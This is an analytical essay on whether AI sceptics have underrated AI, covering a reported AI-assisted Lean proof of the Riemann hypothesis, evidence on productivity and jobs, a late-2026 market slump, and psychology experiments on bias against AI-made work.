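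Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that only days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus was that the hypothesis would be settled in 2035. A month before that, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. It warns that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. According to Williams, superforecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent. Asked how likely an effort of this kind was to succeed over a 40-day period, Claude answered 0.05 per cent and described anything above 0.5 per cent as badly miscalibrated.

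One surprise does not show that 10 per cent was a bad forecast, since one in ten events given that probability should happen. But all these forecasts were wrong in the same direction, and the people and the AI making them had no obvious wish to belittle AI. In September 2024, Marcus called it "misleading" for an OpenAI employee to suggest that AI might solve the hypothesis. He was mistaken, but so were people who follow AI closely and had two more years of evidence, so his error alone is poor evidence that he was in denial.

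Sceptics also can't easily say now that the Riemann hypothesis was never a real test. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. He was among the first to check that an AI had helped prove it, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that two independent checkers had accepted the full proof by that evening.

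### How much of the proof was Claude's

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but argued that people were reading too much into it. He first pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work for months, and that as far as he could tell, AI could not have done it alone.

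Alpöge has described who did what. He wanted to adapt a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier relative of the hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov's trick was to build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and to make each of these zeros a repeated one, as x = 3 is for (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each is a zero m times over, then

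m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m.

The more repeats Stepanov could build in without raising the degree too much, the more tightly he could limit the number of solutions. Nobody knew how to get such repeats with whole numbers. Alpöge had a simplified problem in which two ideas seemed to combine well, and he steered the work towards the real problem it resembled. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from advanced number theory, with each lift taking the place of one repeat. A sum over numbers up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts.

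Marcus is right that a human chose the direction, and Claude's failure in August suggests that this mattered. But his description of a brilliant mathematician driving the process leaves out that Claude was the expert for much of the work. Alpöge writes that he has little mastery of that part of number theory and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work was also quicker than Marcus implies, since Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

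Some of the guidance came indirectly from another AI. The first entry in the timeline is a result that OpenAI had published on 6 October as part of a mass release. Alpöge recognised in it a version of Stepanov's method without the repeats. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report in *Quanta Magazine* and contrasts Alpöge's long collaboration with this release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

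These results are the best answer to the objection about human guidance, because a person who types one request does not guide the work that follows. They do not show that a single prompt would have been enough for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's earlier *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number of problems the model tried at about 4,000, so it made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten, though that is still a better record on famous open problems than any human mathematician has achieved.

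### Length, new ideas and Lean

Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". That is the length of a written version that Alpöge generated but did not publish because he thought it was unreadable. Alpöge predicted that others would soon shorten the argument, and his colleague Luke Sernau did so within five days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Sernau, working with others at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Six checkers accepted it. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

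Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in the ordinary style of number theory, with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but the central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the guide did not prove, so readers have to turn to the Lean code for those. The objection that people cannot yet follow the proof is therefore stronger than the objection to its length.

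After only two days, Marcus said the proof contained no new techniques or concepts "so far as I have heard". The chain of theta lifts does look new, however. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists chains of about √x lifts among the tools that supply the argument's one hard estimate. Other mathematicians will have to find out whether the idea is useful for anything else.

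His strongest objection concerns Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds of people over several years. Nothing comparable exists for medicine or business. Marcus calls Lean an "AI solving system", which exaggerates its role, since Lean mainly checks arguments and Claude and Alpöge had to find this one. But checking is still very important. Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, whereas several without one had. An AI that can produce brilliant proofs can also produce convincing false ones, and without a checker people may take weeks to tell them apart.

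Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far they have. He says less about AI now operating the proof checker. Mathematicians used to spend months or years translating a proof into Lean, but in 2026 they could ask a model to do it.

### Whether the ability extends beyond mathematics

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had made the same comparison two months earlier. When AI solved a famous problem in fluid flow in September, Scientific American quoted him calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but he meant that mathematics would never be the same. Marcus's comparison fits Lean better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue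 could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers letters.

He has better reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to work where answers are harder to check. Two other results from the autumn of 2026 help show how far that success extends.

In October, the news agency AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical codes. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of the list had been solved since mid-September. Decodings of Napoleonic letters can be checked without a library like Mathlib, because a wrong key almost always produces gibberish and the right one produces sensible French.

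Proteins are a harder case, since only a laboratory can show whether a design works. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes using general models to design proteins to attach to five chosen targets. Laboratory tests found signs of attachment for all five. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News, and specialised biology models had helped to write the sequences and choose the candidates. The results are evidence that the ability extends beyond formal proof, but the designs are far less reliable than a Lean certificate. A success rate of one in nine is useful only because a laboratory can test many designs and discard most of them.

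In both cases AI did well because it was fairly easy to check whether an answer was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, draws almost the same boundary as Marcus around what AI can do well. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because engineers can test whether one AI system is better than another, so AI may become very good at AI research itself. Marcus emphasises tasks that lack such a test, such as negotiating a contract. Williams allows that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

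### Whether a proof must give understanding

Some critics deny that the Lean code is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. They point out that proof has a special place in mathematics because a mathematician can, in principle, go through an argument alone and see that the conclusion follows, without relying on anybody's word. A reader who accepts 17 million lines because a program approved them is trusting the program and the people who wrote it.

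De Toffoli and Duede know that traditional proofs leave gaps, take background knowledge for granted and often contain small mistakes. Mathematicians usually justify such proofs by saying that someone could, with enough effort, expand them into a complete formal argument of the kind Lean checks. On this view, the readable proof is an approximation of a formal ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal, now that they can have complete formal arguments that explain nothing.

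The worry about computer proofs is much older than language models, although redefining "proof" just after a machine has produced the most famous one does look very like the AI effect. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. The Fields medallists' complaint about AI also rests on the value of understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, as admitting that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

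De Toffoli and Duede make a good case about what mathematicians want, but it has little bearing on what AI can do. Until November, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. If a proof needs human understanding, people still have to supply that, but Alpöge and Claude have supplied the part nobody had managed in 167 years.

On the same day, a 940-page draft appeared that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written towards a proof of his own without using AI. People could read and discuss it, which they could not do with the finished proof. But within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, and Masullo himself said it was far from ready.

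### Promises that failed and errors that remain

Enthusiasts have a long record of failed forecasts of their own, of which Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists is only one.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | They could not in 1985, and still cannot |
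| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in Texas in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months | This was not true of the software industry by that September, though Amodei later said it was true inside Anthropic |

Simon and Newell, pioneers of AI, were right that a machine would win at chess but wrong about when. That error matters, even if it was their only one, because people plan around dates. A student who gave up chess in 1958 because of their prediction would have needlessly lost a career. Sceptics should also be judged on timing. Someone who said in 1965 that machines would not do all human work within 20 years was right. Someone who says "not soon" about a thing that happens the next year is as wrong as Musk was about his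 taxis.

Highly capable systems also still make ordinary mistakes. Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. If such mistakes occurred at random, a voter who asked five questions would have had a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.86⁵) of getting at least one bad answer. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and Claude one time in three. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, but the non-profit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

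That October, Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude were in the middle of their proof. The public chatbot was a different model, but the difference between the tasks probably matters more. Election officials move polling stations and deadlines, and old web pages stay online with the previous year's dates, while the rules of arithmetic never change. No program rejects a wrong deadline the way Lean rejects a wrong step, so a voter who trusts a wrong deadline may discover the mistake only on arriving to vote.

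## Whether capability has turned into economic effects

An AI system can prove a famous theorem without having any economic effect. Someone who calls AI a bubble, or expects it to change little, may doubt that the technology is useful, that it has raised output, or that AI companies are worth what investors pay for them. These doubts can be right or wrong separately. The internet, for example, proved useful even though investors overvalued many internet companies in the late 1990s.

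Technology shares were far too expensive in March 2000, even though people were already shopping, banking and writing to each other online and American productivity had been growing unusually fast for about five years. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. Mounk points out that the Nasdaq stood four times higher a quarter of a century after the crash, and concludes that the hype was justified. Mounk is right about the internet, but the people who said in early 2000 that the shares cost too much were also right. The Nasdaq's gain works out at about 5.7 per cent a year, and investors in 2000 could not have bought some of the companies that produced it, such as Google, which had not yet sold shares to the public, and Facebook, which did not exist.

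### Spending and use

In a 2025 VentureBeat article, Rosenberg cited two surveys to argue against the claim that AI is a bubble. McKinsey reported that 20 per cent of organisations were already getting tangible value from generative AI. Deloitte found that 85 per cent raised their AI investment in 2025 and 91 per cent planned to raise it again in 2026.

Investment is weak evidence of usefulness because it reflects what managers expect, and in a bubble those expectations are wrong. Telecoms companies laid a huge amount of optical fibre in the late 1990s, and much of it went unused for years. Managers may also buy AI because their rivals have. Deloitte's percentages count a firm that spent an extra thousand dollars the same as one that spent an extra billion. Both consultancies also sell advice on adopting AI. The 20 per cent figure is more relevant, but it hardly supports Rosenberg's case.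 If the two surveys covered similar organisations, about four times as many were increasing their spending as were seeing any tangible return.

Better figures on AI use became available in 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey of businesses conducted every two weeks, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives a later figure. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey of individuals.

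| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 17 to 20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| American firms using AI (Census Bureau, via Lichtenberg) | 25% | Reported in December 2026 |
| Americans using generative AI for work (Real-Time Population Survey, via Allen) | About 41% | November 2025 |

Firms and employees give such different answers partly because most firms are tiny. Suppose nine shops employ five people each, a tenth firm employs 55, and only the large one uses AI. Then only 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 55 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that does. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Some employees also use chatbots without their managers' knowledge.

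The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in "any" business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. Comparing the new figures with the old ones therefore exaggerates the growth. The rise to 25 per cent came after the change, so it is probably real.

None of these figures measures benefit. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft its advertisements and one that has automated its accounts both count as users. Profits would not be a reliable measure either. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by a tenth and competition forces prices down by as much, customers gain and nobody's profit rises.

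### Trials with programmers

Researchers have studied programming more closely than any other use of AI at work. The result doubters could most fairly cite came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

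The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their own code well. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company had found an average gain of 26 per cent, mostly among junior staff. The two results are compatible, since a newcomer has more use for suggestions than someone who has maintained the same program for years.

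METR (2026) tried to repeat its experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster, again with an interval that included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent said they held back certain tasks in case METR made them do those without AI.

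Participants' choices about which tasks to include in a study can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 20. But if she keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the results will show that AI saves her no time.

Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong programmers' estimates had been in 2025, reported the smallest gains.

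METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by having everyone speed up the same model-training script. People randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Better models therefore seem to help people more. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot update the 19 per cent figure.

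### More code but not much more software

The largest studies outside the laboratory also find that programmers produce more with AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They estimate that engineers who took up AI agents, which can carry out long tasks semi-independently, completed about 24 per cent more pull requests (packages of changes to a program) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted for the four months of the study and was in addition to any gain from AI tools the engineers already had. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of them.

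A company gains only if the extra code becomes a working product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined whether it does, using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent, but not one of 8 per cent, which most managers would welcome.

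Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review, in which one programmer checks another's work. When programmers used agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for changes. For example, a project might need 40 hours of writing code, 20 of review, and 40 of planning and testing. If AI lets programmers write code twice as fast but adds ten hours of review, the project takes 90 hours instead of 100, so the team finishes only 11 per cent more projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports a similar pattern among 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and failures grew several times faster.

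This evidence contradicts the claim that AI coding tools do nothing, but it supports the claim that, as of early 2026, they had not greatly increased what software firms deliver.

### Layoffs and hiring

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so serious losses among engineers remain possible.

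Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The true number of AI job cuts could be higher, because few companies announce their reasons, or lower, because blaming AI looks better than admitting weak sales. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the damage is clearest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and that young technology workers have been hit especially hard. Layoff counts also miss the jobs that firms never fill. Wilkins cites August research by Goldman which found that AI was holding back hiring, though only in a narrow set of industries and workers.

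Over the same period, building data centres added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend, though many will disappear once the buildings are finished. These jobs are a real economic effect of AI, but they come from investment and would exist even if the data centres never earned a profit.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman considers the wave delayed and expects hiring and firing to stay low for one more year, a forecast that can be checked when the year ends. Sceptics reply that employers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

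### Waiting for firms to reorganise

Mounk argues that a technology from outside an industry raises productivity only after firms change how they work, which can take many years, but he gives no date. The bottleneck in code review illustrates this, because firms bought AI tools that write code but kept a review process designed for human programmers. Computers are a good precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

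But precedents like this come from technologies that succeeded. Meta's managers also asked for patience while the company lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality. If we take every disappointing figure as a sign that firms need more time, no figure could count against Mounk's argument.

Mounk's argument can be tested. If he is right, firms that have redesigned their work around AI should outperform similar firms that have only bought subscriptions. Gains should grow with the number of years since a firm adopted AI, and new companies, which have no old habits to unlearn, should do better than established ones. His argument has the best chance of holding in the software industry, but he would be wrong about that industry if firms had rebuilt their reviewing and testing around agents by 2030 and still finished no more projects than their rivals.

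An early test comes from Anthropic, which has probably gone further than most companies in reorganising around AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result favours Mounk's view, but an AI laboratory is full of people who understand the technology and want it to work, so a hospital or an insurer may take much longer to see similar effects.

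### The market fall of November 2026

Shares are in a bubble when their prices are far above anything that future profits could reasonably justify. The standard formula for a company whose payments to shareholders grow steadily is

price = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's payment, r the annual return investors require and g the growth rate. If D is $10 billion, r is 9 per cent and g is 6 per cent, the company is worth $333 billion. If investors lower their forecast of growth to 5 per cent, it is worth $250 billion. A quarter of its value has gone, although nobody has changed their mind about whether its products work.

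CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's figures, reports that AI-related companies worldwide are expected to make more than $1 trillion of capital investments in 2026. If equipment costing $1 trillion lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, it has to bring in about $264 billion a year after running costs. The figure is somewhat lower if some of the money goes on buildings, which last longer than chips. AI could be very useful and still not earn that much, particularly if competition keeps its price down.

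Investors became much less confident in November 2026. On the 5th, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in local ballots, the S&P 500 index of large companies fell 4.4 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists fears about construction delays, financing and the returns on AI spending. Analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses in building could endanger about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity America expected to add in 2028. Their concern was whether companies could supply enough AI, not whether people wanted it.

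The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, lost 10.4 per cent in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020 according to Faisal's *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (2026). It had partly recovered by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reports that it was still up about 7.2 per cent on the year. One month of prices is too little to tell whether a bubble has begun to burst or investors briefly panicked over politics.

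Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on that same Friday, 20 November, just after the market closed. Two days later, Marcus asked why the proof wasn't rescuing the market. He doubted that its methods would carry over to other work, and argued that AI is neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment. He quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that solving the hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better", and Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who doubted that it would immediately widen Anthropic's profit margins.

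Kahn and Krier are right that nobody can sell the theorem, but it could still have moved prices by persuading investors that AI would soon do other valuable work. A lack of response would therefore be mild evidence that investors shared Marcus's doubts. However, Marcus was writing on a Sunday, and his only evidence was that Anthropic's stock had barely moved in after-hours trading. On Monday the Nasdaq-100 rose by more than 6 per cent. That does not prove him wrong, since sharp rebounds are common after a crash and the index covers many companies that had nothing to do with the proof.

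A betting market on mathematics reacted much more clearly. Mowshowitz quotes a report that in one week the odds rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028. He thinks this was an overreaction. Unlike shareholders, those traders were betting on what AI can prove rather than how much money it can make.

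## Whether a sense of threat explains the dismissals

Rosenberg diagnoses the dismissals as grief, claiming that people underrate AI because it threatens them. Supporting this claim would require evidence that AI makes people feel threatened and that this feeling lowers their estimate of what AI can do. The second is much harder to show, because people also underrate AI when they know little about it or overestimate their own skill.

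A researcher could test whether threat causes denial by recruiting 400 translators and randomly assigning half to read that AI will soon end their profession and half to read about something harmless. All of them would then predict how many of 100 unfamiliar passages an AI system will translate acceptably, and would be paid for accurate predictions. If threat causes denial, the threatened group should predict lower numbers than the other group, even though they have just read how capable AI is. Several experiments come close to this design, but each measures something slightly different.

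### Ideas of human nature

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people discussing the matches often sounded defensive to the pair and soon turned to what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes, ten of which they thought AI already shared, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people supported this division.

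About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterwards they rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential, though Simmons does not say how large the difference was. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 people and found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. They considered whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and concluded that this could not fully explain the effect.

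Santoro and Monin found that their participants valued love and humour more without valuing logic any less. They call this the "AI Effect", but under the older effect of that name, people would value logic and language less now that machines handle them well. Santoro and Monin had expected this decline too, but did not find it.

The studies measured people's ideas of human nature, not whether they denied AI's capabilities. Someone could believe that AI reasons very well and respond by deciding that there is more to being human than reasoning. That would be a change of values, and it may even depend on accepting what AI can do.

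The ratings do not prove that anyone felt threatened, either. A person who has just read about birds may describe a bat by its fur because fur distinguishes it from a bird. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes a similar effect in an experiment where people watched a robot that danced and showed emotion. Watching it made human beings seem less human when its abilities were comparable to a person's, but more human when the researchers said that it also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision. Comparison explains both results, since we notice our similarities to things that resemble us and our differences from things that do not. A defender of the threat theory could reply that the superhuman robot was more frightening, but it would be odd to feel rivalry over X-ray vision.

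Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

### Judging an argument by its author

If people's attitudes distort their judgement of AI, those who think it cannot reason should rate its arguments too low, and those who think it can should rate them too high. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, tested for this among students at a Chinese university. The study used two versions of a paper one student had submitted on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. Wenxin Yiyan, a Baidu chatbot, wrote the first version, and the student wrote the second himself.

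The researchers did not say which argument came from the chatbot, but about nine in ten of the first 129 students guessed correctly. In a second round with new volunteers, half rated the chatbot's argument below the student's, 32 per cent rated it above, and the rest rated them equally. Students who favoured the human version often mistook its fluent digressions for logic, while those who favoured the chatbot's version praised its evidence, which the chatbot had made up. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's views on whether AI can reason influenced their ratings, both for and against the chatbot.

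That result would be important because it would mean that enthusiasts also see what they expect to see. But the evidence for it is weak. The researchers used only one pair of texts. In the first round, they asked students for their opinion of AI writing after the ratings, so students may have thought well of AI because they liked its text, rather than liking the text because they thought well of AI. In the second round, students who preferred the chatbot's text gave AI's logic an average score of 3.46 on a six-point scale, while those who preferred the human text gave it 3.76. Either the paper's columns are mislabelled or the data contradict its conclusion.

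The researchers also did not measure fear. A student may doubt that AI can reason because of a lecture on how language models work rather than fear. One student, on realising that the chatbot had written the text he thought was better, wrote "Oops" and said that he still preferred it.

### The same work with a different label

Experimenters can isolate the effect of an AI label by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about its origin. In one such experiment, 2,753 people in the United States read a short story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had written it and told the others that a participant in an earlier study had. Readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story as less creative, less enjoyable and of lower quality. Because only the label differed, the lower ratings show a real bias against AI's work.

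The bias may have come from readers' other impressions of the story. Those who knew about ChatGPT also found the story less authentic and less moving, and thought less effort had gone into it. Once the researchers controlled for any one of these impressions, the label no longer lowered the ratings. In a related experiment, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens, but animal characters made no clear difference. The animal result weakens one possible explanation, that readers want an author to have lived something like the story, because nobody has lived as an alien or an animal.

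An analysis pooling experiments on how consumers respond to AI labels found an average penalty of 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.29. This is small, and the results vary so much that the true effect in a new setting could be anything from a penalty of 1.20 standard deviations to a bonus of 0.78. If the effects follow a bell curve, the label would do no harm, or would help, in about a third of settings.

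Research on AI art comes closest to supporting the threat theory. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* reports research by Kobe Millet and colleagues, who found that people who firmly believe creativity is unique to humans are more likely to mark down AI art and feel less awe when they look at it. AI art contradicts that belief, so they may be defending it. They may also simply be applying it, as someone who thinks art must express a life could do without feeling threatened. In either case, they are judging how much a picture is worth to them, not denying that AI can produce it.

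The penalty can also disappear when people have to pay. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market in computer games. People designed some games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. Players then said how much of their earnings they would give up to play each game instead of the plain one it had started from. On average, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be chance. Without labels, players could not tell the games apart, and put the chance of a human designer at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human-designed ones.

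This is good evidence that a dislike of machine-made things need not affect what people buy. But the human designers had also worked with AI, and players could see this on the label, so they never had to choose between a machine-made game and a purely handmade one. People may also care less about who designed a one-minute game than about who wrote a poem.

### Overruling an AI lie detector

People can reject an AI's conclusions as well as its creations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of which contained lies. Each account came with a fictitious AI lie detector's verdict and confidence level. The detector was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others.

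Participants followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their interventions either made no difference to the detector's performance or made it worse.

Wounded pride seems to play some part in this. The participants overestimated their own ability to spot lies, although earlier research has found that untrained people do no better than chance. But a fear of losing human supremacy would not explain why they objected most to accusations, because a machine shows the same skill when it correctly recognises an honest person as when it correctly recognises a liar. Loconte and colleagues explain that part of the result better: people normally assume others are honest and find it socially risky to call someone a liar. The participants might have been just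 as reluctant to accept an accusation from a human expert, and repeating the experiment with one would test this.

### Professionals who compete with AI

If threat distorts judgement, it should do so most in people who earn their living from the skill that AI is acquiring. In one of their studies, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 such people: 51 who developed games or worked in the video-game industry, 70 graphic designers and 59 makers of online content. Like the amateurs in an earlier study, they designed games with the coding agent and predicted what players would pay. Some then watched the AI design a game by itself.

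Before seeing the AI's idea, the professionals expected its game to sell for 17 cents less than their own, and the amateurs expected 9 cents less. But players offered more for the AI's games than for either group's. The human designers had three rounds of changes and could play their game between rounds, while the AI had to describe its whole design in one message and could not test it.

The professionals' larger error fits the threat theory, since they had more to lose. But they also had more reason for confidence, because players rated their games 0.21 standard deviations below the AI's on a combined score for fun, creativity, polish and clarity, compared with 0.34 below for the amateurs' games. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that such a forecast depends on the designer's opinion of both AI and themselves, and people tend to overestimate their own performance. Researchers could separate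 the two by asking each designer to predict how the AI would do against another professional's game. Accurate forecasts would then mean that the designers had been overrating themselves, while forecasts that still favoured the human would mean that they had been underrating AI.

Both professionals and amateurs changed their forecasts and put the AI ahead as soon as they had read its one-paragraph idea, before the coding agent had built the game. This change is harder to reconcile with denial. The payment hardly explains it, since an accurate forecast of a game's price earned only ten cents.

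After watching the AI, designers made games that players found more creative and more polished, but their pride in their own games fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.05). The drop is small and might be due to chance. If it is real, people can feel diminished by a machine and still judge its abilities fairly.

Interviews with workers give a more vivid example of people who feel threatened by AI and also believe it is capable. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals say they are afraid of becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". They clearly feel that AI threatens their dignity, but this fear only makes sense if they believe AI can do the job.

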